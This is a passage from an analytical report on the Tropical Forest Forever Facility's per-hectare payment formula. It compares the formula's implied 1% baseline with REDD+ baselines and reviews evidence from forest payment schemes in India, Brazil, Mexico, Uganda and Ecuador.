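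The canopy range, the one-hectare unit and the fire-only rule remain proposals until the operations manual appears. The manual should take shape in the second half of 2026, according to Plans-for-the-Planet's *First TFFF pledges since COP30 but the UK keeps things interesting* (2026). FAO's *Tropical Forest Forever Facility* (2026) says that FAO, Brazil's forest service and Norway's International Climate and Forest Initiative scheduled an update on eligibility and monitoring for 29 September. FAO also planned to help seven countries with their monitoring in 2026, including Brazil, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It will have to revise its eligibility guide once the facility settles the rules.

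## Paying for the forest that stands versus paying for reductions

The facility needs two numbers from its satellite maps: how much forest is standing and how much was lost. REDD+ needs a third, the baseline. REDD+ pays by the tonne of carbon dioxide, but its formula works the same way in hectares:

*payment* = *price* × (*baseline* − *actual loss*)

For a country that clears less than 0.3% of its forest and has no fires, the facility's formula is:

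*payment* = $4 × *hectares standing* − $400 × *hectares cleared*

Brazil presents these as different kinds of scheme. In its February 2025 comparison with REDD+, TFFF gave the facility's benchmark as the previous year's forest cover, where REDD+ uses an agreed level of emissions. But the facility's formula can be rewritten as a reduction payment. If *H* hectares are standing and the country clears *D* hectares, then:

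4*H* − 400*D* = 400 × (0.01*H* − *D*)

The right-hand side is a payment of $400 for every hectare by which the country's clearing falls below a baseline of 1% of its forest. Suppose a country with 50 million hectares of forest clears 100,000. It earns $200 million minus $40 million, or $160 million, under the facility's own formula. Under the rewritten one, it has cleared 400,000 hectares less than its baseline of 500,000, which at $400 per hectare also earns it $160 million.

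The 1% is derived from the multiplier and is not an official figure. If each cleared hectare cancels the payment on 100 others, the payment reaches zero when a country has cleared one hectare in every 100. If the doubled deduction applies to all clearing, the formula becomes 800 × (0.005*H* − *D*), which pays $800 for each hectare by which clearing falls below a baseline of 0.5%. If the operations manual limits the doubling to clearing above 0.3%, the implied baseline is 0.65%.

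If the investment fund earned too little to pay $4, the price would fall but the baseline would stay at 1%.

The facility therefore still needs a reference point, but it uses the same one for every country, which avoids arguments over each country's history. The 1% baseline is generous. Average yearly forest loss was 0.31% in one of the two datasets that Brazil's planners used and about 0.63% in the other, so a country with ordinary clearing would stay below the baseline without doing anything.

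The membership rules still take some account of past clearing, since the February 2025 draft would have limited any yearly increase in clearing to 0.1%. A government that cut clearing very sharply one year might struggle to stay within that limit the next, so it would have some reason to reduce clearing gradually.

### Why inflated baselines are a problem

Suppose a REDD+ buyer offers a country $400 for each hectare by which its annual clearing falls below its average over the previous five years. If the country raises that average by 10,000 hectares, it gains $4 million a year without protecting any more forest. It could do this by letting farmers clear more before the deal starts or by choosing a mapping method that shows more past loss. Under ART-TREES, a baseline can never rise, which limits this after the first deal, so the incentive is greatest before the first baseline is set.

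The best-known evidence of inflated baselines comes from private projects. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, examined 27 voluntary REDD+ projects in six countries. They matched each project with a comparison area made up of forests elsewhere that had similar characteristics, faced similar pressure and had lost trees at a similar pace before the project began. They then compared later clearing in the two areas with each other and with the developer's baseline.

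Eighteen of the projects had published enough about their baselines to check. Their developers had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide. West and colleagues estimated that only 5.5 million of those, or 6.2%, would reflect real reductions. By November 2021, buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their own emissions, almost three times that estimate.

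West and colleagues suggest several causes. Some developers may have assumed that an alarming past trend would continue when it did not. Baselines also tended to stay fixed for ten years, even if crop prices or government policy changed. And some developers may have inflated their baselines to sell more credits. The researchers had seen the effect of outdated trends in an earlier study of the Brazilian Amazon, where the government reduced clearing after 2004. Projects there had based their baselines on the years before, so they were likely to claim credit for the government's reductions.

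These were projects, not countries, and West and colleagues think that baselines set by government agencies for whole regions would leave less room for gaming. Aquino and Espejo (2025), in *Financing Forests*, go further and call the baselines of government-run REDD+ programmes "extremely conservative". Both have an interest in the matter because Aquino works for Brazil's environment ministry and Espejo for the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, a World Bank programme that issues REDD+ credits. A government that earns money against its own baseline has much the same motive to inflate it as a private developer, though it probably faces more outside scrutiny.

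The facility's implied baseline is also inflated. A country that clears 0.2% of its forest is paid as if it would otherwise have cleared 1%. But no country can raise that 1% by clearing more forest beforehand or by revising its record of past clearing. Overpayment also does less harm than it would in a carbon market. When an airline buys a credit that represents no real reduction and uses it to justify emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, the atmosphere is worse off than if the credit had never existed. The facility issues no credits, so an overpayment wastes money but does not permit anyone to pollute.

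### Rewarding countries that never cleared much

A common baseline also changes which countries get the money. Suppose two countries each have 50 million hectares of forest. One has always cleared 0.05% a year, while the other long cleared 0.25% and has just cut that to 0.2%. If a REDD+ buyer pays $400 for each hectare of clearing avoided relative to a country's own past rate, the first country earns nothing and the second earns $10 million. The facility would pay the first $190 million and the second $160 million.

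Some REDD+ standards make an exception for a few heavily forested countries with little clearing, letting them sell credits for keeping it low on the assumption that it would otherwise have risen. Guyana used this exception to sign a $750 million contract with the oil company Hess, running from 2022 to 2032. The flat baseline doesn't require anyone to judge whether clearing in Guyana was about to rise.

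A stock payment also deals more simply with forest that a country saves and later loses. If a REDD+ buyer pays for a hectare this year and a rancher clears it next year, the buyer has paid only to delay the clearing. Credit standards cover such losses by keeping some credits in reserve. The facility needs no reserve because the country earns $4 in the year the hectare stands and takes the deduction in the year the rancher clears it.

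### What each extra hectare costs

The drawback of this simplicity is that most of the money goes to forest that would have survived anyway. Suppose the country with 50 million hectares would clear 0.2% a year without the facility. To earn a larger payment, its government hires inspectors, and clearing falls to 0.15%. The facility pays $170 million and saves 25,000 hectares, or $6,800 per hectare saved. A buyer who knew the true baseline and paid $400 for each hectare saved would pay $10 million for the same result. The other $160 million is what the country would have received if clearing had stayed at 0.2%.

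| Clearing without the facility | Clearing with it | Hectares saved | Facility's payment | Cost per hectare saved | Payment against a perfect baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 | $160 million | None saved | $0 |
| 0.2% | 0.15% | 25,000 | $170 million | $6,800 | $10 million |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 50,000 | $180 million | $3,600 | $20 million |
| 0.2% | 0% | 100,000 | $200 million | $2,000 | $40 million |
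| 0.4% | 0.2% | 100,000 | $160 million | $1,600 | $40 million |

In both the top and bottom rows, the country clears 0.2% and earns $160 million. The two cases would look identical on a satellite map, but the facility has halved clearing in one and achieved nothing in the other. The facility can pay without knowing which is true because its payment formula doesn't use a baseline. Anyone judging whether the money is well spent still needs one, and has to estimate how much clearing would have happened without the payments.

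Comparing the facility with a perfect baseline is also unfair, because nobody has one. If a buyer paid $400 for every claimed hectare and the baseline was so poor that only 6.2% of the claims were real, as West and colleagues estimated for credits, each hectare actually saved would cost about $6,500, close to the facility's $6,800. With a reasonable baseline, under which half the claims were real, the cost would be only $800.

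The facility could cut the cost without weakening the incentive. If it paid $2 a hectare and deducted 200 hectares for each one cleared, clearing would still cost the country $400 a hectare. The country in the example would then earn $70 million with deforestation at 0.15%, or $2,800 for each hectare saved. At $1 a hectare and a deduction of 400 hectares, it would earn $20 million, or $800 for each hectare saved. But a generous baseline is expensive partly because it keeps more countries in the scheme. The implied baseline would fall to 0.5% in the first case and 0.25% in the second, and any country with a higher deforestation rate would earn nothing.

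In *Improving Tropical Forest Financing* (2025), Bård Harstad, an economist at Stanford, objects that a country has nothing more to lose once its deductions reach the full payment, because the facility then pays zero instead of sending a bill. If voters elect a government that prefers mining and farming to forests, it can give up the payment and clear as much as it likes. Harstad would replace the payments with loans that a country repays only if its clearing passes a threshold, such as 0.1% or 0.2%, so that heavy clearing would cost it money. He also thinks loans would do more to bind future governments. They would still need a reference point, which he would leave the parties to negotiate.

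### Whether the payment is a fee for a service

Supporters of the facility reject dividing the payment by the hectares it saves. Aquino and Espejo write that the TFFF "does not require additionality". They argue that a forest country continues to bear the cost of protection after it has brought clearing under control, while the whole world enjoys the benefits. On this view, the $170 million buys a year of carbon storage, rainfall and habitat from almost 50 million hectares, at about $3.40 per hectare. Supporters therefore consider the payment justified even if the forest would have stood without it.

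The comparison with rent is imperfect because a landlord can evict a tenant who stops paying, while a forest country can withhold its forest's carbon storage only by destroying the forest. If it would never do that, other countries would get the same storage without paying, though they might have other good reasons to pay.

The reply is stronger where protection costs money. Forest agencies have to keep paying for inspectors and patrol flights even in years with little clearing, and clearing may return if they stop. A REDD+ baseline drawn from the last five years would miss this, because it would assume that clearing would have stayed low without the spending. This is still a claim about additionality, namely that the forest would not have stood without continued spending. It means the true baseline for a country like Brazil is higher than its recent clearing suggests, so the facility saves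 more hectares than a comparison with last year would show.

In its study for Regnskogfondet, Vista Analyse listed as an advantage that the scheme supports all of a country's rainforest, not just the parts under pressure. If a government later considers building a road into an untouched region, the deduction for deforestation will already be in force, whereas the people running a REDD+ programme would have to forecast the road. Paying $4 a year for decades is an expensive way to protect any one hectare from this risk, but it may be worthwhile for a whole region because roads tend to bring clearing along their full length.

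Another argument for paying for standing forest is fairness. A country that left its forest alone for a century gave up farmland and timber, as did one that recently stopped clearing, and it seems perverse to pay only the second. This argument does not depend on whether the money changes anything. But the facility is an odd way to pursue fairness, because it pays by area and not by sacrifice or need. A country whose forest is too remote to farm has given up little, yet it would earn the same $4 a hectare as one that turned away soy companies. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the poorest countries in the scheme's region, would currently receive nothing.

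Supporters can reply that the money would not otherwise have gone to forests. Aquino and Espejo stress that the facility and REDD+ do not compete because they draw on different investors. That may be true of how the fund raises its money. But once the facility has earned $170 million, it could divide the money by any formula its members agreed on, including one that paid more for reductions. The cost of each extra hectare still matters when they choose that formula.

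Buyers of REDD+ credits worry that if the facility pays a country to protect its forest, the same protection cannot count as a result of REDD+. Aquino and Espejo answer that the facility's payments, though substantial, would not be enough on their own to address the causes of deforestation, particularly in countries that clear a lot of forest. If they are right, the facility would need help from other programmes to save many hectares, and would be only partly responsible for those saved.

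### How strong the incentive is

The amount a government loses for each hectare cleared may matter more than the total it receives. If its deforestation rate is below 0.3%, a country that allows a hectare to be cleared loses $400 that year and $4 every year after. At a discount rate of 5% to 10% a year, the lost $4 payments are worth $40 to $80 today, ignoring the inflation adjustment. The total loss is $440 to $480 per hectare, or $840 to $880 when the $400 deduction is doubled.

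The Government of Brazil roughly estimated the annual profit from soy at $400 a hectare. At the same discount rates, $400 a year for ever is worth $4,000 to $8,000 today. The ordinary deduction and the lost future payments together equal 6% to 11% of that value. With the doubled deduction, the total is 11% to 21%.

So a government could not buy out soy farmers with this money. But soy is a demanding test, because much cleared land becomes pasture, which usually earns less. And if the treasury collects a tenth of the farmer's profit in tax, it gets only $40 a year from the cleared hectare, a present value of $400 to $800. The deduction is roughly as large, so a finance minister who thought only of revenue might be nearly indifferent to whether the forest is cleared.

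The incentive should work best where clearing forest earns the state nothing. TFFF argued in February 2025 that much forest loss is either illegal or the result of bad policy, such as farm subsidies. A government may lose no tax revenue by cracking down on land grabbers and could save money by ending a subsidy, so $400 a hectare may be enough to justify either step. The same amount may not be enough to justify restricting large, legal farms with political allies.

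The incentive looks weaker still as a carbon price. Brazil's 2024 note assumed that an average hectare holds 200 tonnes, which it treated as carbon dioxide. On that basis, a $400 deduction is worth $2 for each tonne of carbon dioxide that clearing releases, and an $800 deduction is worth $4. If the figure is instead tonnes of carbon, as the note's wording might suggest, burning it all would release about 733 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the deductions would be worth about 55 cents and $1.09 a tonne.

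Aquino and Espejo assume that REDD+ credits will sell for $15 a tonne in 2030. At that price, a country would earn $3,000 for each extra hectare it spares on the lower estimate of the forest's carbon, and about $11,000 on the higher one. Even the lower amount is at least seven times the facility's ordinary deduction per hectare.

That advantage depends on finding a buyer. By TFFF's count in early 2025, the Green Climate Fund and the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility had together paid countries $661.5 million for REDD+ results over several years. TFFF forecasts payments of $3.4 billion a year. A country that could draw on both TFFF and REDD+ payments would have both incentives, which seems better for most governments than either one alone.

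### Why the climate talks chose baselines

Governments considered paying for standing forest long before Brazil's proposal. Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica brought deforestation into the UN climate talks in 2005 with a plan to reward countries for reducing it. India later argued that countries that had kept or expanded their forests deserved payment too. Aquino and Espejo note that the resulting agreement, which became REDD+, covers both conserving forest carbon and cutting emissions, but that the money has gone mainly to emissions cuts.

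REDD+ pays for reductions partly because it was developed under a climate treaty, where countries measure progress in tonnes of emissions. A forest that stands untouched does not lower a country's emissions from one year to the next. Many governments also expected companies in rich countries to pay for REDD+ by buying credits instead of cutting their own emissions. That trade leaves the atmosphere no worse off only if each credit represents a tonne that would otherwise have been emitted. If countries could sell credits for all the carbon in their forests, they would put a vast number on the market, and almost none would represent a change in emissions. A baseline, however unreliable, was the only way to limit credits to those changes.

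Several researchers tried to combine the two approaches while the rules were still open. In 2008 Andrea Cattaneo, then at the Woods Hole Research Center in the United States, proposed a "stock-flow mechanism". Countries would earn money for reducing emissions, but the scheme would hold back part of each payment and share the pooled money among countries according to how much carbon their forests contained. If a country was due $400 for each hectare it spared and the scheme held back a quarter, the country would receive $300 and the pool $100. Countries with little clearing would have a reason to join, which would also make leakage into them less likely. But the pool would fill only if countries reduced emissions, and holding back a larger share would weaken the reward for doing so.

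Bernardo Strassburg and colleagues published a different mixture in 2009, which they called combined incentives. They gave each country two baselines: its own past emissions and the emissions it would have if it lost forest carbon at the world's average rate. A weight, which negotiators could set anywhere between zero and one, determined how much each baseline counted. In hectares, with *a* as the weight, their formula is roughly:

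*payment* = *price* × [*a* × (*own past loss* − *actual loss*) + (1 − *a*) × (*average rate* × *forest area* − *actual loss*)]

If *a* is zero, a country's history no longer affects the result, and the formula differs from the facility's only in its reference rate. Strassburg and colleagues used the actual average, while the facility's deduction implies 1%. At $400 a hectare, a country with 50 million hectares that cleared 0.2% would earn $22 million under their formula, using the lower of the two averages that Brazil's planners found (0.31%), while the facility would pay it $160 million.

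Using a global average as the reference rate makes the scheme much cheaper because it pays only countries that do better than most. It would also exclude a large share of the countries whose forests are in danger, and if negotiators kept updating the average, each country's payment would shrink as the others improved. Brazil could choose a more generous rate partly because it was not trying to produce credits, so the facility's hectares do not need to add up to a real cut in emissions.

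*Creating a Multilateral Wealth Fund for a Global Public Good* (De Nevers, Lay and colleagues, 2018) presented the facility's forerunner as a way to pay for reduced deforestation, but also recommended setting it up to support global public goods. The facility's flat payment of $4 per hectare serves the second aim, and its deductions serve the first.

### What the $4 is a price for

In the first concept note, the Government of Brazil arrived at the rate of $4 per hectare by dividing the fund's forecast surplus of $3.9 billion a year by roughly a billion hectares of forest. The rate was not originally an estimate of what a forest is worth, and a fund twice the size would have produced a rate near $8 for the same trees.

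*TFFF*, a report by Mary Louise Malig and Pablo Solón (2025) for two campaign groups, the Global Forest Coalition and Fundación Solón, uses this history to criticize the scheme. The first concept note had promised to correct a market failure by giving a value to the services forests provide, including carbon storage, clean water, fertile soil and wildlife. Malig and Solón question whether $4 could cover all of these, and conclude that the figure reflects the expected return of an investment fund.

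They are right about where the number came from, and a rough calculation supports their view that it is far too low as a valuation. If permanently keeping a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air is worth $15, then at 5% interest, storing it for a year is worth 75 cents. At that rate, a hectare that holds 200 tonnes would earn $150 a year for its carbon alone. The flat rate also doesn't reflect how much carbon different forests hold. The peatlands of the Congo Basin store around 30 billion tonnes of carbon, according to The Jakarta Post, yet an eligible hectare of peat forest would earn the same $4 as a thinned-out hectare on ordinary soil.

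But a payment can protect a forest without matching its full value, as long as it exceeds what the owner gives up by not clearing. Harstad, in *How (not) to conserve tropical forests*, argues that the global value of tropical forests is far greater than the cost of conserving them. If so, both sides gain at a wide range of prices, and the buyers don't need to pay the highest. The $400 or $800 deduction is then the figure to compare with a farmer's or a treasury's gain from clearing. Even that looks too low compared with the gain from soy, which is a more damaging criticism than the small size of the $4 payment.

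Malig and Solón's deeper objection is to the belief that people will look after nature only once it has a price, which they call green capitalism. They blame the pursuit of profit for the destruction of nature. On this view, $400 a year would be no better than $4, because a forest's survival would still depend on what investors earn. In practice, governments that come to see protection as something they sell may feel entitled to stop in years when the fund does badly and the payments shrink.

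The facility's supporters could drop the language of valuation without changing any of the rules, and to some extent they have. In February 2025, one of the TFFF's stated aims was still to "create a new asset by attributing a value to forest ecosystem services". In the corresponding list that September, the TFFF instead promised a new way to pay for results and "financial recognition" for the people who look after forests, although the same document still referred elsewhere to valuing what forests provide. Recognition is a more modest claim and easier to defend, since a payment made in recognition isn't expected to equal what the forest is worth, but it does less to explain why a government should turn away a soy company that wants the land.

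## What happened where governments and landholders were paid by the hectare

The facility has not paid any country yet, so nobody knows how governments will respond to its payments or deductions. Older schemes offer some clues. India and Brazil divide part of their tax revenue among states or municipalities according to how much forest or protected land each has. Several other countries pay farmers and villages for each hectare of forest they keep.

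### Sharing tax revenue by forest cover

India runs the largest scheme of this kind. About every five years, a Finance Commission recommends a formula for dividing federal tax revenue among the states, based on factors such as population, area and poverty. Since 2015 the formula has included forest cover, which initially determined how 7.5% of the money was divided. *Encouraging State Governments to Protect and Restore Forests Using Ecological Fiscal Transfers* (Busch and Mukherjee, 2017) cites a government estimate that this would distribute $6.9 billion to $12 billion a year, or about $174 to $303 per hectare of forest. That is at least 40 times the facility's rate per hectare. The lower total is about twice the facility's target for annual payments to all its members.

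Studies have not found a clear effect of the payments on forests. Busch and Mukherjee compared forest cover across states and saw no increase from the payments, though they had not expected one after only a year or two. Researchers then looked at budgets, since a state that wanted more forest would probably spend more on looking after it. *Ecological Fiscal Transfers and Subnational Budgets* (Busch, Kapur and Mukherjee, 2019) found that forestry budgets had grown, but by much less than state budgets overall, which grew by 42%. A later study that Busch co-wrote found that the payments had not increased forestry budgets, according to Mongabay-India's *No increase in forestry budgets of states due to ecological fiscal transfers* (2020).

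Budgets are an imperfect guide, because a state can protect forest without spending anything, for example by refusing a mining permit. A simple correlation between payments and forest cover would be no better. States with more forest get more money by design, so the two would be correlated even if the payments had changed nothing.

The formula probably explains much of the weak response. The payments for 2015 to 2019 depended on how much forest each state had in 2013, so a state that let a mining company clear a hectare in 2016 lost none of that money. It would lose money later only if the next commission kept forest in the formula and used a newer map, and Busch and colleagues suspected that states weren't sure it would. If states had been sure, the incentive would have been strong, because losing a hectare would have cost them $174 to $303 a year for five years. That is roughly $870 to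 $1,515 in total, or two to four times the facility's ordinary deduction.

States can also spend the money on whatever they like. Busch and colleagues explain that the commission wanted partly to promote the ecological benefits of forests and partly to compensate states for the income they give up by keeping them. The payments achieve the second aim even if they save no trees.

Forest has stayed in the formula since then. Its weight rose to 10% in 2020 and, according to a comparison by Bank of Baroda (2026), remains at 10% in the Sixteenth Finance Commission's *Report for 2026-31*. The previous formula counted only dense forest, but the new one also counts open forest and gives different weights to different densities, according to Down To Earth's *16th Finance Commission overhauls forest formula, rewards open forests, growth*. If denser forest gets the higher weight, a state will lose some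 money when loggers thin it, which would not happen under the facility's single canopy threshold.

The new formula also rewards states whose forest grew between 2015 and 2023. Those years have passed, so the reward can influence what a state does only if the state expects the next commission to offer a similar reward.

India is a poor test of the facility's deductions because its states faced no immediate penalty for clearing forest. It is a better test of the flat payment. A government that receives a large sum for forest it already has may not spend more on protecting it.

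Brazilian states have used tax revenue in a similar way for longer. Under the ICMS Ecológico, named after the state sales tax that funds it, states give more money to municipalities with more protected land. At least 15 states have adopted a version since the early 1990s, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Rewarding Conservation*. States don't pay a fixed rate per hectare. Municipalities share the available money, so each protected area earns less as the number of protected areas grows.

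Ruggiero, Pfaff and colleagues (2022) studied data from 1987 to 2016 for 1,467 municipalities in six states of the Atlantic Forest region. They found that the scheme increased the share of land in state and municipal reserves, but that the effect declined. Droste, Lima and colleagues, in *Municipal Responses to Ecological Fiscal Transfers in Brazil*, also found that states with the scheme had a higher share of protected land. That could be partly because states that already have many reserves have more reason to adopt the scheme, to compensate the municipalities that host them. But they found signs that municipalities had created extra reserves in response to the money.

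Most of the new reserves placed few restrictions on land use. The Ruggiero study found that the scheme's effect on "Environmental Protection Areas", which are reserves of this kind, was almost seven times its effect on other reserves, according to FAPESP, São Paulo's state research foundation. These areas bring in less money than strict reserves, but they also restrict landowners much less, so a mayor can create one without upsetting many voters.

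The effect on deforestation is harder to measure. *Transferências Fiscais Ecológicas* (2026), a Brazilian discussion paper, estimates that the scheme reduced net deforestation by about 143 square kilometres (14,300 hectares). Results varied widely by state. Rondônia and Mato Grosso were among the states that improved most environmentally, while Goiás added little protected land but used the extra money efficiently to improve public services.

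A government could not increase its income from the facility just by declaring a reserve, because satellites would measure the trees. But it could look for similarly easy ways to meet the rules, such as letting loggers thin forest instead of clearing it. New members could also lower the facility's rate per hectare, as new reserves do in Brazil.

### Paying landholders

Programmes that pay landholders are usually called payments for ecosystem services. Peru's programme, whose rate is the closest to the facility's, pays communities 10 soles (roughly $3) for each hectare of forest, on condition that they preserve the forest within their legal boundaries and follow an agreed spending plan. Contracts last five years. There is little evidence about whether this works. Before *¿Son las transferencias directas condicionadas efectivas para detener la deforestación* (2023) examined the programme's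 effect between 2011 and 2019, there had been only one evaluation, which covered just the pilot.

Costa Rica's programme has been studied more. A review, *Emerging Evidence on the Effectiveness of Tropical Forest Conservation*, cites an estimate that the programme had an average conservation effect of 11% to 17% in the country's northeast. According to the review, *Do Payments Pay Off?* (Arriagada, Sills and colleagues, 2015) found no measurable effect on the farmers' income or welfare. The review takes this as a sign that farmers have reasons other than money for taking part. Some of them might have kept their forest without the payments.

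In *Forest Conservation and Slippage*, Alix-Garcia, Shapiro and Sims (2012) compared land in Mexico's national programme with similar land whose owners had also applied, and found that the payments halved deforestation. But without the programme, owners would have cleared only about 0.8% of this land a year, so it saved about one hectare a year for every 250 under contract. The facility would start from a lower rate. A country that cut its annual clearing from 0.4% to 0.2% of its forest would save one hectare a year for every 500.

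The payments had more effect where forests were at greater risk of being cleared. In Chiapas, a southern Mexican state where farming is expanding into the forest, participating communities ended up with 12% to 14.7% more forest between 2007 and 2013 than they would otherwise have had, according to the same review. In *Sustained participation in a Payments for Ecosystem Services program reduces deforestation*, Charoud, Costedoat and colleagues (2023) followed land in the region through repeated contracts and found benefits mainly where the threat of clearing was high.

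### A randomized trial in Uganda

All of these studies compare people who joined a programme with people who didn't, and the two groups may differ in ways that researchers can't see. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in western Uganda that avoided this problem by choosing 60 of 121 villages at random, through public lotteries. From 2011 to 2013, a local conservation charity offered private forest owners in those villages 70,000 Ugandan shillings ($28) a year for each hectare of forest they left uncut. Owners who joined had to enrol all of their primary forest, and the charity's staff made spot checks for freshly cut trees.

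The average owner had about two hectares of forest, which would earn $56 a year. That was 5% of the average household's annual income, or 16% of the median household's. Even so, only 32% of owners signed up. Most of the others hadn't heard of the programme, didn't know what it was about or found it hard to enrol, and some worried that it was a trick to take their land. Of those who joined, 88% kept to the conservation terms.

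The researchers used satellite images sharp enough to show the crown of a single mature tree, so they could detect selective cutting as well as clearing. After about a year and a half, villages without the programme had lost 9.1% of their tree cover, compared with 4.2% in villages with it. The difference was about 5.5 hectares per village, with a standard error of 2.7 hectares and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 10.7. The payments probably slowed clearing, but the true effect could have been very small or nearly twice the estimate.

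The trial was also designed to detect leakage, in which protecting one forest shifts cutting elsewhere. The researchers measured tree cover across each whole village, so the result would not have improved if an owner had protected the enrolled forest but cut trees on other land in the village, or made a deal with a neighbour outside the programme. They also found no sign that owners had started cutting in government forest reserves, or that timber dealers had moved on to the villages without payments. They couldn't rule out extra cutting elsewhere in Uganda, since wood and charcoal from the area are sold nationally.

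The programme may have hurt some poorer people. Owners patrolled their land more and let fewer neighbours gather firewood on it. The neighbours owned no forest, so they received no payments themselves.

Jayachandran and colleagues estimate that the programme's payments and running costs came to $0.46 per tonne of carbon dioxide temporarily kept out of the air. Based on their figures for the forest's carbon, that is about $260 per hectare spared. In the earlier example of a country that cut its clearing from 0.2% to 0.15%, the facility paid $6,800 per hectare saved.

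The Ugandan programme was so cheap because owners were clearing trees so fast, and those who joined would have cleared at least as much as their neighbours without payment. The researchers calculated that if the 32% who joined had been the owners least likely to cut trees, the charity would have had the same number of people to pay, but the programme would have had no effect on tree cover.

Uganda lost 2.7% of its forest a year between 2005 and 2010. That is more than five times the facility's eligibility ceiling, so a country clearing forest that fast would not qualify.

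The $260 bought only a delay, because the programme ended after two years. The researchers had no data on what owners did next, so they calculated the benefits under three assumptions. They valued each tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air permanently at $39.

| What owners do when the payments end | Delay in clearing | Benefit for each $1 spent |
|---|---|---|
| Cut everything they had postponed at once | 1 year on average | $0.80 |
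| Clear 50% faster than usual until they catch up | 3 years on average | $2.40 |
| Return to their usual rate and never catch up | 2 years, permanently | $14.80 |

The benefits were smaller than the costs if owners immediately caught up on the clearing they had put off, and almost 15 times the costs if they never did. The researchers consider the second case the most relevant to a programme that keeps paying, though they call the extrapolation very tentative.

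### Making owners enrol all their forest

The Ugandan charity required owners to enrol all their primary forest, but most programmes let people choose which land to enrol. *Designing Cost-Effective Forest Conservation Programs* (2024), from the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, gives the example of a landowner who has 20 hectares of forest and plans to clear four. If she can choose, she enrols the other 16, clears the four as planned and is paid without changing anything. If she must enrol all 20 or none, she has to give up the clearing to be paid.

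Santiago Izquierdo-Tort, Seema Jayachandran and Santiago Saavedra tested this idea in Chiapas. They randomly offered some farmers the usual Mexican contract, which let them choose which parcels to enroll, and others a contract that covered all their forest. Both groups were offered payment, so the comparison shows the effect of the stricter rule, not the effect of payment itself.

Deforestation was 41% lower under the stricter contract than under the usual one, and the reduction came from parcels that farmers would have left out given the choice. The annual clearing rate was 5.7 percentage points lower, which implies that farmers with the usual contract were clearing nearly 14% of their forest a year. By the researchers' figures, saving a hectare cost about $400 under the stricter contract and about $2,100 under the usual one.

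According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Redesigning Payments for Ecosystem Services in Mexico to Increase Cost-Effectiveness*, the trial included only 63 farmers in five communities, so the true effect could be quite different. Under the stricter contract, 71% of farmers complied, compared with 94% under the usual one. The stricter contract still saved more forest overall because the farmers who complied with it saved much more.

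The facility applies the same principle to countries, so Brazil couldn't enrol the remote western Amazon and leave out the districts where ranchers are clearing land. The main exception is dry forest and savannah, which the scheme excludes, much as the landowner's contract excluded the four hectares.

But governments still choose whether to join, and in this respect the facility looks more like the usual Mexican contract. Governments that expect little clearing can join without changing anything, while the eligibility ceiling excludes governments that expect a lot. The members could therefore be mostly countries that would have kept their forest anyway, as in the Ugandan researchers' calculation where the effect fell to zero.

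### When Ecuador stopped paying

In 2008, Ecuador's government started Socio Bosque, a programme that paid private landowners and communities to conserve their forest. It offered $60 a year for each of the first 20 hectares and $30 for each of the next 30, with lower rates for larger holdings, according to *Ecuador's Socio Bosque Program* by Initiative 20x20.

Most of the enrolled forest would have survived without the payments, even during the years they were made. *Are government incentives effective for avoided deforestation in the tropical Andean forest?* compared land in the programme with similar land outside it between 2008 and 2014. Without the payments, individual owners would have lost about 3.4% of their enrolled forest over the whole period, and communities about 1%. The programme covered about 1.25 million hectares of community land and saved 11,227 of them.

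Ecuador's government then unexpectedly stopped paying for two years. In *What happens when the money runs out?*, Etchart, Freire and colleagues (2020) compared the land of 63 affected private landowners in the Ecuadorian Amazon with that of similar owners who had never joined. Jones, one of Etchart's co-authors, had earlier found that the payments cut annual deforestation by 0.4% to 0.5% among 63 smallholders in the programme. During the suspension, owners near roads and elsewhere under high pressure to clear did not maintain these gains, while those under low pressure continued to conserve more forest than their neighbours.

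The sample was small and the owners were not chosen at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of this result. But the result makes economic sense because, as CIFOR-ICRAF points out, farming or ranching becomes more profitable than conservation again once payments end. The payments had mattered most where people wanted to clear the land, and those were the places that lost forest when the payments stopped.

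Some gains last after payments end. Ecuador also paid highland communities to keep their animals off communal grasslands, and most households kept them off after those payments stopped in 2015. Many had already sold their animals or moved them to lower ground, so resuming grazing would have been expensive. In part of the Brazilian Amazon, owners started clearing again when a local programme ended, but they did not catch up on the clearing they had postponed. A decision to keep forest is probably easier to reverse than a decision to sell a herd, since an owner with a chainsaw can start clearing right away.

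Etchart and colleagues also interviewed landowners and held group discussions before, during and after the suspension. Many owners did not know their rights under their contracts. The government could stop paying with little explanation, and the owners had few ways to object.

A forest country in the facility would face a similar risk whenever the investment fund did badly. Unlike an Ecuadorian farmer, it could respond by allowing more clearing without breaking a promise to anyone but the facility. That freedom would help the country but put the forest at greater risk. The Ecuadorian results suggest that the damage would be concentrated along roads and farming frontiers, and that remote forest would mostly be unharmed.

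### When the recipient is a government

In the Ugandan trial, the person who received the money usually also decided whether to cut the trees. A national government does not clear most of the land itself, so it has to change what farmers, loggers and ranchers do, and some of them are powerful or hard to reach. A finance minister who wants the money might still lose the argument to an agriculture minister who wants more soy grown.

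The money would also matter less to most governments than it did to the Ugandan households. Brazil's estimated first payment of $568 million is large for a forest agency but very small beside the federal budget. A government could spend it on forest protection and cut its own forest spending by the same amount. The public list of policies that the facility requires is a stricter condition than India places on its states, but nobody could tell from it what the government would have spent without the payment.

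Governments also have powers that landholders lack, such as ending farm subsidies or evicting land grabbers, and these may protect far more forest than a contract with one owner. We can't infer from the landholder studies how often governments will use these powers for $400 a hectare.

A government that passed the money on to landholders would avoid a deduction of $400 for each hectare it saved, or $800 at the higher rate. Saving a hectare cost about $260 in Uganda, while in Chiapas it cost about $400 under the stricter contract and $2,100 under the usual one. These results suggest that a government might make a profit by paying landholders under a well-designed programme, but could lose a great deal of money under a poor one.

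Even the good results came from places where people were clearing forest very fast. If owners would otherwise clear only 0.8% of their land a year, as in Mexico's national programme, and a payment of $28 a hectare halved that rate, each hectare saved would cost $7,000 before administration. The government would therefore have to know where clearing was about to happen and spend the money there. It would also have to keep paying, because if an owner clears the land two years later than planned, the deduction is delayed but still applies.

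## How the investment fund is meant to earn the payments

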